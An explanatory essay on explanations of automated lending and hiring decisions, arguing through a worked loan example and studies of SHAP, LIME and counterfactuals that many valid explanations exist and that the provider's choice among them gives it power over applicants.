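# The Power of Those Who Choose the Explanation: Automated Decisions and the Recipient's Options

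## Explanations of automated decisions and the argument about power

Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the model produced its result for one person, and is often no longer than a sentence. Some laws require organisations to give these explanations, and researchers in explainable artificial intelligence develop software that generates them.

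Even when an explanation is true and clear, there is a worry about who chooses it. A refusal usually has several true explanations, and an organisation that gives only one of them influences whether the person reapplies, contests the decision, goes to a competitor or gives up. The argument comes from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a paper from a 2020 computer science conference on fairness and accountability.

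### The parties

The explanation provider is the party that gives the explanation, usually the organisation that made the decision. The explanation recipient is the person who receives it, usually the person the decision is about. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) introduces the terms with the examples of a bank explaining its decision to a loan applicant and a hiring agency explaining its decision to a job applicant.

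There are exceptions on both sides. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that an outside examiner may ask for the explanation on the person's behalf. The provider may also not own the model, so it may have a say in how to explain the model but not in how it works.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model uses three features, a feature being one item of information about a person: annual income, years in the current job, and debt. The lender counts income and debt in units of $10,000 and computes

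score = 2 × income + 3 × years in the job − debt

The lender approves applicants who score at least 10. One applicant earns $30,000, has been in her job for one year and owes $20,000. Her score is 6 + 3 − 2 = 7, so the lender refuses her.

Each possible applicant can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. Applicants who score exactly 10 lie on a flat sheet through that space, called the decision boundary. Those on the boundary or on one side of it are approved, and those on the other side are refused. Our applicant's score is three short of the 10 needed to reach the boundary.

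Barocas and colleagues draw a similar picture with only income and length of employment. Real models are larger, and their boundaries can be curved. Bordt and colleagues assume dozens or hundreds of features per person. But anyone can check a claim about the small model by hand.

The formula is short enough that the lender could print it in the refusal letter. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In this example, however, the lender keeps the formula private, so the applicant does not know it. The average applicant earns $40,000, has two years in the job and owes $10,000, which gives an average score of 13. Two of the three kinds of explanation below need an average for comparison.

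### Three kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Each extra $10,000 of income adds two points to the score, so the applicant could have made up her three missing points with another $15,000:

*"If you had earned $45,000 instead of $30,000, we would have approved your loan."*

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularised this form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, and their loan example happens to use the same two figures, in pounds. Under their definition, some variables change while all the others stay the same, and the ideal explanation changes as little as possible. To find such an explanation, software typically searches for the nearest point on the other side of the decision boundary.

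A principal-reason explanation is a short list of the factors that counted most against the person. US lenders must give one when they refuse credit, in a document called an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender using the checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* might tick a single line:

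*"Principal reason for credit denial: length of employment."*

The line contains no figure, so the applicant has to guess whether one year was too short or too long. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, permits this. It states that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

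The same document allows various methods of selecting the reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In the example, she gets 3 points for length of employment, where the average is 6. She gets 6 for income, where the average is 8, and -2 for debt, where the average is -1. Length of employment has the largest shortfall, so it comes first on the list.

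Barocas and colleagues call both counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons feature-highlighting explanations, since each names a few features and omits the rest. A counterfactual measures the applicant's distance from the decision boundary, while the selection methods that the CFPB describes measure her distance from an average of other applicants. So a counterfactual tends to pick out features on which she narrowly fell short, and a list of principal reasons tends to pick out those on which she looks most deficient.

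Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in a decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behavior near one person's case and uses the linear model's weights as the attributions. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from the average prediction and adds the person's features one at a time. It records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, then averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

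For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, all that averaging comes down to one multiplication: the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Income contributes 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, time in the job 3 × (1 − 2) = −3, and debt −1 × (2 − 1) = −1. In words:

*"Compared with our average applicant, your time in the job lowered your score by three points, your income by two and your debt by one."*

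These numbers add up to six, the gap between the average score of 13 and the applicant's 7, but she missed the loan by three points. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* that a counterfactual explains a decision, whereas an attribution explains a score. In their hiring example, a candidate would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python. SHAP ranks other features above Python, but changing those might not have got her the interview.

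### What explanations are for

Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for explanations from the recipient's perspective. An explanation should help people understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time.

To contest a decision is to challenge it as mistaken, unfair or unlawful. If the applicant has been in her job for three years but the lender's file has the wrong start date, she can tell where to look from a notice that names length of employment. Recourse is the ability to obtain a different decision by changing something about oneself, for instance by earning more. It is possible only if the person can change the relevant feature. Greene and colleagues remark that a job applicant can improve her Python but cannot change her native language.

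The two feature-highlighting forms reflect different ideas of what an organisation owes the people it judges. Barocas and colleagues interpret a list of principal reasons as a justification, which assumes that a person deserves to know which factors dominated the decision. They interpret a counterfactual as practical guidance, which assumes that she needs to know how her choices affect outcomes. Congress intended the US notices to serve both purposes in part. The legislative history of the credit statute describes rejected applicants learning "where and how their credit status is deficient", and treats this as education.

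Organisations have their own reasons to like short explanations. They can make the model as complex as they wish without revealing it, which protects trade secrets and makes the model harder to game. Software can write the explanations, which seem to satisfy the law in both the United States and Europe. Barocas and colleagues list these advantages, then discuss four hidden assumptions on which the usefulness of such explanations depends.

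### The argument in five premises

Barocas and colleagues make their argument in running prose, much of it in a short passage headed "The burden and power to choose". The argument can be laid out in steps, with five premises.

1. Many explanations of a decision are valid, and none is uniquely correct. In other words there is no gold standard, no agreed and uniquely correct explanation against which to judge the others. In the example, the sentence about $45,000 and the notice about length of employment are both true of the same refusal.

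2. A usable explanation leaves most of the model out and rests on the provider's choices. Somebody has to decide which features to mention, and how much income should count as equivalent to a year in the job.

3. What the recipient can do depends on which explanation the provider gives. An applicant who reads about $45,000 may go looking for better pay. One who reads "length of employment" may stay where she is and wait.

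4. The recipient cannot see the alternatives. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, invent a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got her loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It is equally true that she would have got it had she identified as male. Bob leaves that out. Alice finds his explanation reasonable, gets a raise, reapplies after two years and receives the loan.

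5. The provider's interests may differ from the recipient's. Bordt and colleagues call such situations adversarial, and contrast them with cooperative ones, such as developers debugging their own model, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation available.

"The Power of Those Who Choose the Explanation" concludes that whoever picks the explanation has power over the recipient, in the sense of influencing what she can and will do next.

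Premises 1 to 4 support that conclusion without premise 5, and all four are needed. The first two mean that the provider has explanations to choose from. Premise 3 means that the choice matters to the recipient, and premise 4 means that she cannot make it herself. If one explanation were uniquely correct, a regulator could require it. If a usable explanation could contain the whole model, the provider would have nothing to select. If every explanation left the recipient with the same options, the selection would make no practical difference, and if she could see the other explanations, she could act on whichever suited her.

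A lender's power over applicants does not depend on its motives. A lender that wants the best for its applicants has the same power as one that wants to be rid of them. The divergence of interests in premise 5 is needed only for the further claim that providers will misuse the power. The two claims should be kept separate because proof that lenders always choose explanations for the applicant's benefit would refute the claim of misuse without showing that lenders lack the power.

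The original paper respects this distinction. It says the power can serve "for good or ill" and illustrates this with interest rates. A lender that tells an applicant how to qualify for a loan must have a particular rate in mind. It might let her name the rate she wants. It might instead pick the rate it believes is right for her, which is well-meant but paternalistic, or the rate likely to earn it the most. Unless there are standards or the applicant has a real say, the lender alone decides which of these to do.

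They also call the power new and largely unanticipated. A lender already has power over applicants because it can refuse them. People demand explanations to give applicants some of that power back, but an explanation has to be partial, so the lender gains a second power, over what applicants learn about the refusal.

Parts of this argument appeared earlier. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another, and found that they select one or two causes from a very large number, with some bias, and that listeners rarely expect the complete cause. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) drew on that survey in *Explaining Explanations in AI* and came close to the argument about power. They noted that the explainer and the listener can have different motives, and warned that malicious explainers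 could choose explanations that subtly discourage people from contesting a decision. The danger in that warning comes from malice, so the warning already relies on premise 5. A year later, at the same conference, Barocas and colleagues added the claim that the power exists whatever the explainer's intentions.

Some later work returns to the question of misuse. Goethals and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with the point that choosing the explanation lets providers promote their own welfare, and they list what a provider might gain. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that ranks below another available one by the provider's own criterion. Bob's choice fits this definition. He had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, but he gave Alice one that changes two and withheld one that changes only her gender.

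## Why one decision has many valid explanations

Premise 1 is that a refusal has several valid explanations and that none of them is uniquely correct. We can use the loan example to check whether fully understanding a model would reveal the one real reason for a decision. Unlike complicated modern models, the loan model has no hidden parts. It is the single formula 2 × income + 3 × years in the job − debt, which gave the applicant 7 of the 10 points she needed.

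### The nearest change

She is three points short. Earning $15,000 more or staying another year in her job would each add three points and reverse the refusal. Paying off her whole debt would add only two, so it would not be enough on its own. She could also clear the debt and earn $5,000 more, or earn $7,500 more and stay another six months. Infinitely many combinations add up to three points, and any of them would take her to the decision boundary.

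To find the smallest sufficient change for a counterfactual explanation, the lender has to decide how much income counts as equal to a year in the job. If it picks $5,000, then earning $15,000 more is as large a change as three more years in the job, so one more year is a much smaller change. If it picks $20,000, then earning $15,000 more is equal to only three quarters of a year, so the increase in income is the smaller change.

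The formula contains no such exchange rate, and one derived from its weights would not identify a nearest change. A year earns as many points as $15,000, so at that rate the two changes are exactly the same size, and so is every combination of them. The lender could instead use the spread of each feature among its applicants, or the effort each change requires of people. Both methods are sensible, but they may give different answers.

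The explanation also depends on how the software combines changes in several features. Suppose that $10,000 of income, one year in the job and $10,000 of debt each count as one unit. If the software adds up the changes, the smallest sufficient change is one more year in the job, for a total of 1 unit. If it measures straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary is only 0.8 units away, and reaching it takes about $4,300 more income, eight more months in the job and $2,100 less debt. Bordt and colleagues list the choice between these two measures among the settings that change what a counterfactual method returns.

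### The comparison group

A lender must compare the applicant with other people to list the principal reasons for a decision, but it needs no measure of nearness. The CFPB's official interpretation describes one comparison with all applicants and another with only those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The lender may calculate each group's averages while developing the scoring system or while using it.

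Suppose the averages given earlier for all applicants date from when the model was developed, and more recent applicants earn less and owe more. The applicant's shortfalls, in points, are then as follows.

| Comparison group | Average applicant | Income | Length of employment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved | $40,000, 1.2 years, $16,000 debt | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All applicants, at development | $40,000, 2 years, $10,000 debt | 2 | 3 | 1 |
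| All applicants, recent | $32,000, 2 years, $15,000 debt | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 |

The applicant's main problem is income when she is compared with people who only just got a loan, but length of employment when she is compared with applicants in general. If the lender gives two reasons, the second also depends on the date of the averages, because it is income with the older figures and debt with the recent ones. A lender can give her any of these reasons and still follow the guidance. The guidance also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method it describes.

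The same thing happens with more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and examined a declined applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to her lower score. When she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, her use of revolving credit contributed most. Both groups had passed, so a lender that always compares declined applicants with successful ones still has to choose which successful ones to use.

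Feature attributions have the same problem if they rely on a comparison group. For the lender's formula, the shortfalls in the table are also the applicant's SHAP values with the signs reversed. LIME, which uses no comparison group here, would return the weights themselves, 2, 3 and −1, for every applicant. Both outputs are correct. LIME's numbers describe how the score responds to small changes, and SHAP's describe how one person's score differs from other people's.

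Bordt and colleagues built a toy dataset with two groups of people, say men and women, and computed SHAP values for one person. When they changed the comparison group from members of that person's own group to the entire dataset, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

### Features that act together

The lender's formula only adds and subtracts, so another year in the job adds three points for every applicant. In a more complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on another. Heavy use of a credit line might matter little for someone with a long credit history and a great deal for someone with a short one. An explanation method then needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two features.

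LIME fits its linear model to the predictions for many slightly altered copies of the person and gives more weight to the closer copies. The result depends on the number of copies and on how quickly the weight falls with distance. SHAP estimates what the model would predict if only some of the person's features were known. It fills in the unknown features with values from other people, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. In principle it does this for every combination of known and unknown features. With 20 features there are 524,288 combinations for each feature, so the software normally uses only a sample of them.

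Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use an invented applicant to show why the rule for joint effects matters. A short credit history and high credit utilization together raise the model's estimate of her risk by 4 units, but neither has an effect alone. Past delinquency raises it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for adverse action notices that uses a relative of SHAP, and it would split the joint effect equally between credit history and utilization, at 2 units each. A notice with two reasons would therefore name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower her estimated risk by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. If that figure were a mistake, the notice would give her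 no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank each factor by how much the result would change if only that factor changed. That works for this applicant but fails when a model applies a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so a lender using this method would attribute the penalty to neither.

### Measurements of disagreement

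Much of the early evidence on real data dates from 2022 and 2023. Bordt and colleagues used the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants described by 20 features. With a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. They also generated counterfactuals for a typical person from a gradient boosted tree and tested them on a logistic regression that had made the same decision about that person. Fewer than half still worked.

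Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual algorithms on a single refused applicant from another dataset, Australian Credit. SEDC changed only the entry for having a bank account, while DiCE changed only the entry for other investments. WIT changed all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex, and GeCo found no counterfactual. A provider could have included any feature it liked in the explanation by switching algorithms.

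For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One data scientist recalled a loan denial for which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

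Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit data than on a criminal justice dataset with only seven features, and LIME and SHAP agreed well on images. In a follow-up study, they showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with a background in machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

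The methods have developed since then, but measurements from 2026 still show substantial disagreement. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the person and the method the same and reran SHAP with a different random sample of background data. For a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, two runs produced different leading features 42.9 percent of the time. A more advanced sampling technique reduced this to 32 percent. On German Credit, the usual leading feature came first in about 96 percent of runs, but individual cases could still vary a lot. For one refused applicant, the first run highlighted the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the second highlighted savings, checking account and credit history.

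This variation is partly noise, which larger samples reduce. But a lender that can rerun the software until it likes the result can still choose the explanation. Hwang and colleagues also tested a shortcut that summarizes the background data as a few typical people. It made the runs much more consistent, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full data. Summarizing the background data changes the comparison group, so the resulting explanations are based on a slightly different comparison.

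Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model. The 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, included only pairs of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and most of the conflict was between types, such as tree-based and linear models. In the study's example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

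These explanations describe different models, and a defendant is judged by only one of those models. The result therefore matters most for organizations that build their own. If two types of model predict equally well, the organization can choose between them, and so choose the reasons it will later give.

*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction.

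None of these percentages is an error rate. Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict between two methods is informative only if both were trying to compute the same quantity. Often they were not, and then agreement would be surprising. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats disagreement as proof that explanations are unreliable, but it supports premise 1. If the methods are correctly computing different quantities, then there are several right answers, rather than a single one that some methods estimate badly.

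### Explanations as answers to questions

Philosophers had reasons to expect this well before the software existed. Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question has a background set of alternatives that varies with context. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than something else. An answer to one may be useless for the other.

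The two methods in the CFPB's interpretation differ in this way. Comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed explains why the lender refused her but approved them, while comparing her with everyone explains why her score is lower than usual. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out a further ambiguity. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a question about a model, but "Why am I not creditworthy?" is a question about the applicant's life, and the model may not contain the answer.

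Whether an explanation is good also depends on what the person receiving it knows and cares about. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, a woman comes back from a work trip with a tan and explains to a friend that she was in Rome. This is a good explanation if he did not know about the trip. If he knew about it, or knew that it had rained in Rome all week, he will still be puzzled. Likewise, an applicant learns little from a notice that her income is low if she already knows it.

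David Lewis reached a similar view. He held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. That history is enormous, so any explanation contains only part of it, and which part is worth giving depends on who is asking.

Lewis also developed the best-known theory of counterfactuals. On this theory, "If she had earned more, she would have got the loan" is true if, among the possible situations in which she earns more, she gets the loan in those most similar to the actual one. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and that the respects that matter vary with context. Michael Morreau later argued that there is no good general way to combine similarities in several respects into one overall similarity. His argument adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking meets a few modest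 conditions. In the loan example, income and length of employment take the place of the voters. The extra year is the smaller change in terms of income, which it leaves untouched, while the raise is the smaller change in terms of length of employment.

A lender can pick an exchange rate and calculate, but it cannot discover the rate by studying the applicant or the model more closely.

### Attempts to single out one explanation

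Some philosophers give context a smaller role. Harding and colleagues quote Michael Strevens, who compares the conventions of communication to the atmosphere that blurs an astronomer's view of the stars. He wants to look past these conventions "to the explanatory facts themselves". On this view, people can choose which causes to mention, but their choice doesn't change what the causes are or how they produced the event. Each refusal may therefore have a core reason that every honest explanation should include.

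In the loan example, the causal facts are completely known, but they do not single out one explanation. A common test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. Her income and her short employment can both pass this test, since she would have got the loan if either had been better. Her debt fails, since she would have been refused even with no debt. The test does not rank the two causes that pass. More permissive versions, which allow other features to take different values, also count her debt as a cause. With an income of $40,000 she would have had 9 points, and $10,000 less debt would then have got her the loan. Strevens may be right that the facts do not depend on who is asking. But a complete statement of them would be the formula and her three figures, so a lender that wants to send one sentence must still choose what to include.

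A mathematical objection starts from the theorem behind SHAP. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed that there is exactly one way to divide a total among contributors that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors who always make the same difference get equal shares.
- A contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each contributor's shares are added too.

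All four sound reasonable for features in a model. If they are right, SHAP values would seem to be a gold standard, contrary to premise 1, that none exists.

But the theorem requires a total to divide and a rule for what each group of contributors would achieve without the others. For a model, that rule comes from the background data. In the table above, the shares for the just-approved group are −2, −0.6 and −0.4. They add up to −3, the difference between the applicant's 7 points and that group's average of 10. The shares for all applicants at development add up to −6, the difference from an average of 13. Both sets meet all four conditions, and each is the only correct division of its total. The theorem does not determine which total to explain. Hwang and colleagues make the general point that Shapley values are unique only for a specified rule of this kind.

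Even if everyone agrees on the comparison group, other choices affect the explanation. Suppose a model uses length of employment but not age, and older applicants tend to have been in their jobs longer. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. It gives age some credit because age helps predict length of employment. Another version ignores such links between features and gives age no credit. *GRANITE* (2026) treats the handling of correlated features and the handling of joint effects as the two main sources of disagreement between attribution methods.

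The explanation also depends on the scale used to express risk. Many credit models use either probability or log odds, a transformation of the probability that makes it convenient to add effects. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a person whose log odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average of the log odds is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to log odds gives 1.05. A method that starts from 2 will divide up a different amount from one that starts from 1.05.

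The four conditions are also open to question as standards for a useful explanation. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, dividing the joint effect equally keeps the most consequential factors out of the notice. Adding other attractive conditions does not help either. According to Sarpong and Commey, a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that no attribution method can be linear, produce shares that add up to the total, and also be faithful to the model in a certain sense.

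A more practical way to narrow the field is to test explanations for faithfulness and reject those that fail. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2019 benchmark in which many popular methods were no better than random at estimating feature importance. But the ranking of the methods changed from one dataset to another, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that tests can do more than exclude unreasonable methods. They compare choosing between two reasonable methods to asking which of two ways of clustering data is more correct.

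Shanklin and colleagues found that tests of explanations give conflicting results. One popular test removes the features that an explanation names and measures how far the model's score falls. Another keeps only those features and measures how much of the score remains. For example, their invented applicant's refusal could be explained by one word, either "utilization" or "delinquency". Removing high utilization lowers her risk score by 4, while removing delinquency lowers it by 3, so "utilization" does better on the first test. But high utilization without a short credit history contributes nothing, while delinquency alone still contributes 3, so "delinquency" does better on the second. The first test measures whether the decision depended on the feature, and the second measures whether the feature was enough to support it. An auditor needs to know which of these the explanation was meant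 to show before using either score.

If the explanations cannot be made to agree, changing the model may help. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to produce similar attributions under two chosen methods. On a housing dataset, the two methods' agreement on which of two features mattered more rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also improved between methods not used in the training, in one case from 56 to 79 percent. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. *GRANITE* keeps the model unchanged and reduces the sources of disagreement by dividing the data into regions in which joint effects or correlations matter less.

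These are real gains, and a lender that wanted to limit its own discretion could use them. Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that their training works partly by making the network more like a linear model. Even if it made the network fully linear, rival explanations could persist, as the loan example indicates. The lender's model there is already linear, with no joint effects, and it still has rival nearest changes and rival main reasons. A simpler model removes the disagreements that complexity causes, but its explanations still depend on the exchange rate between income and time and on the choice of comparison group.

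### How much choice is left

A provider's choice of explanation has limits. For example, it cannot truthfully tell the applicant that paying off her debt would have been enough. It can reduce random variation by using larger samples, and a regulator could ask it to. The purpose of an explanation can also settle some questions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an adverse action notice is meant to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and to show her where she fell short. That purpose favors comparing her with people near the approval line rather than with, say, an applicant who is excellent in every respect.

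They do not think the purpose settles everything. For joint effects, they find good reasons on both sides but no rule that follows from those reasons. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation also shows that a preference for people near the approval line does not determine which of those people to use.

Premise 1 is therefore true with a qualification. Once someone has chosen the question, the comparison group, how to measure distance and how to treat joint effects, there may well be only one correct explanation, or a few that tie. But neither the model nor the facts about the applicant determine those choices.

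The amount of choice also varies from person to person. A second applicant earns $10,000, has two years in her job and owes $10,000. She too has 7 points. Her income puts her 6 points below the just-approved group and 6 below the average at development, and she matches or beats both groups on the other two features. Income also comes first when she is compared with the recent averages, so the lender's main reason will be income whichever group it uses. It could still truthfully tell her that one more year in her job would have got her the loan.

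## What a usable explanation leaves out and takes for granted

According to premise 2, a usable explanation leaves out most of the model and depends on choices the provider makes. Some of those choices, such as the comparison group, concern how to read the model, while others concern the applicant's life and the lender's future conduct. Even a lender that understood its model perfectly would have to make them.

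### Why explanations are partial

Barocas and colleagues give two reasons why feature-highlighting explanations omit so much. One is that models often use so many features that advice about all of them would overwhelm the recipient.

The other reason is secrecy, because each counterfactual reveals a point on the decision boundary. Suppose the lender in the loan example tells the applicant that it would have approved her with an income of $45,000, or with two years in her job, or with an income of $35,000 and no debt. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum of these three features, she can work out exactly whom the lender approves, because only one flat boundary passes through all three points. Larger models take more points, but Barocas and colleagues warn that a wide range of counterfactuals, or an interactive tool for trying out changes, could still reveal enough to reconstruct the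 model. They expect firms that worry about intellectual property and gaming to limit what they disclose.

Secrecy is the weaker reason, since it protects the lender and a law could override it. But publishing a model with hundreds of features would not make it usable, because someone would still have to pick out the few facts that matter to a particular applicant. Even the short loan formula leaves out how people come to earn more or stay longer in a job, which the applicant needs to know.

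Feature-highlighting explanations fill that gap with assumptions, and Barocas and colleagues identify four:

- A change in a feature corresponds to an action in the real world.
- The spread of the training data is enough to make features comparable.
- The features matter only to the decision at hand.
- The model is stable, monotonic and limited to yes-or-no outcomes. A model is monotonic if more of a good thing never hurts.

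### From features to actions

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of $45,000 would have been enough, and she finds a new job that pays exactly that. Her length of employment drops to zero, and her score is 9 + 0 − 2 = 7, the same as before. To qualify on her first day in a new job, she would need to earn $60,000, twice her original income. If she keeps the $45,000 job for a year, she will reach 10 points, but she would also have reached 10 by then if she had stayed in her old job without a raise.

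Suppose she had stayed where she was and received a $7,500 raise after six months. Her score would have been 7.5 + 4.5 − 2 = 10, so half the increase the lender named would have got her the loan.

The lender's statement was true because it described an applicant with a higher income and everything else unchanged, but the real applicant may be unable to raise her income without changing something else. Barocas and colleagues use the same two cases, a job change and a raise, to show that one action can alter several features. They add that an applicant who hears only about income and debt may not know that length of employment counts, and so has no reason to avoid changing jobs. To give useful advice, the lender has to guess which action she will take and how long it will take, and decide whether to warn her about features she should leave alone.

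One technical reply is to search only among changes that a person could make. For *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) wrote software that does this for linear models. Its user specifies which changes are permitted, for example that nobody can get younger and that people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The software finds the easiest permitted change that reverses the decision, or proves that none exists.

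Such a proof is valuable because it identifies people whom the model will refuse whatever they do, but it depends on the limits the user sets. If no feature has an upper limit, a linear model with a single changeable feature offers recourse to everyone, at least in theory. Ustun and colleagues warn that loose limits let a model provide recourse "superficially", for instance by requiring someone to raise her income from $50,000 to $1 million. The method also treats income and length of employment as separate unless someone adds a rule connecting them.

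Causal recourse takes such connections into account. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a person who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach $225,000, and this person's total is $200,000. Under a standard counterfactual, the person would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to qualify ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000). Ignoring causes can therefore make advice too demanding, as it does here, as well as too optimistic, as in the job-change case.

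Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes have no effect on other features. They also compared the two kinds of advice for 50 refused applicants in the German Credit data. As they measured it, following the standard advice took on average 39 percent more effort than following the causal advice for one type of model and 65 percent more for another.

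The lender needs a correct account of what causes what, which Karimi and colleagues concede is rarely available. The lender cannot get this account from the model either, because, as Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) explain in *From What Ifs to Insights*, counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data, which may not match real-world causes. A lender that assumes people get raises by staying in their jobs will give different advice from one that assumes they get them by leaving. Karimi and colleagues also left for later work any actions that change several features at once, and their example is finding a higher-paying job.

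### How often the named features can help

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how often standard explanations name a feature that the person could use to reverse the decision. They define a feature's responsiveness as the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of two thirds. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always leads to approval. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

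They trained three types of model on each of three public lending datasets, including HELOC, which covers home equity lines of credit. For every refused applicant, they generated explanations naming the four features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, and checked whether any of the four was responsive. The results for logistic regression, a standard linear model, were as follows.

| Percentage of refused applicants | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
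|---|---|---|---|
| Could reverse the decision by changing one feature | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Would have to change two or more features | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Could not reverse the decision at all | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| LIME named no responsive feature | 92.7 | 91.7 | 65.5 |
| SHAP named no responsive feature | 77.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |

The last two rows make the attribution methods look worse than they should. In the HELOC data, 59 percent of refused applicants had no responsive feature, so no explanation could have included one. Of the 41 percent who had one, SHAP's explanations included at least one for slightly more than half, and LIME's for fewer than one in five. A lack of responsive features accounts for less of the German Credit result, where nearly three quarters of refused applicants could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature, but SHAP's explanations did not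 include such a feature for any of them.

Removing unchangeable features from the lists helped only partly. For SHAP, the failure rate fell from 77.3 to 70.3 percent on HELOC and from 100 to 65.1 percent on German Credit. Even when a changeable feature lowers someone's score a lot, changing it may not reverse the decision, as with debt in the loan example.

The experiment used public data rather than notices that lenders had sent. It also ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, so real applicants probably have fewer options than the table suggests. But a notice that names two features could still help someone who has to change both, and the test does not count that benefit.

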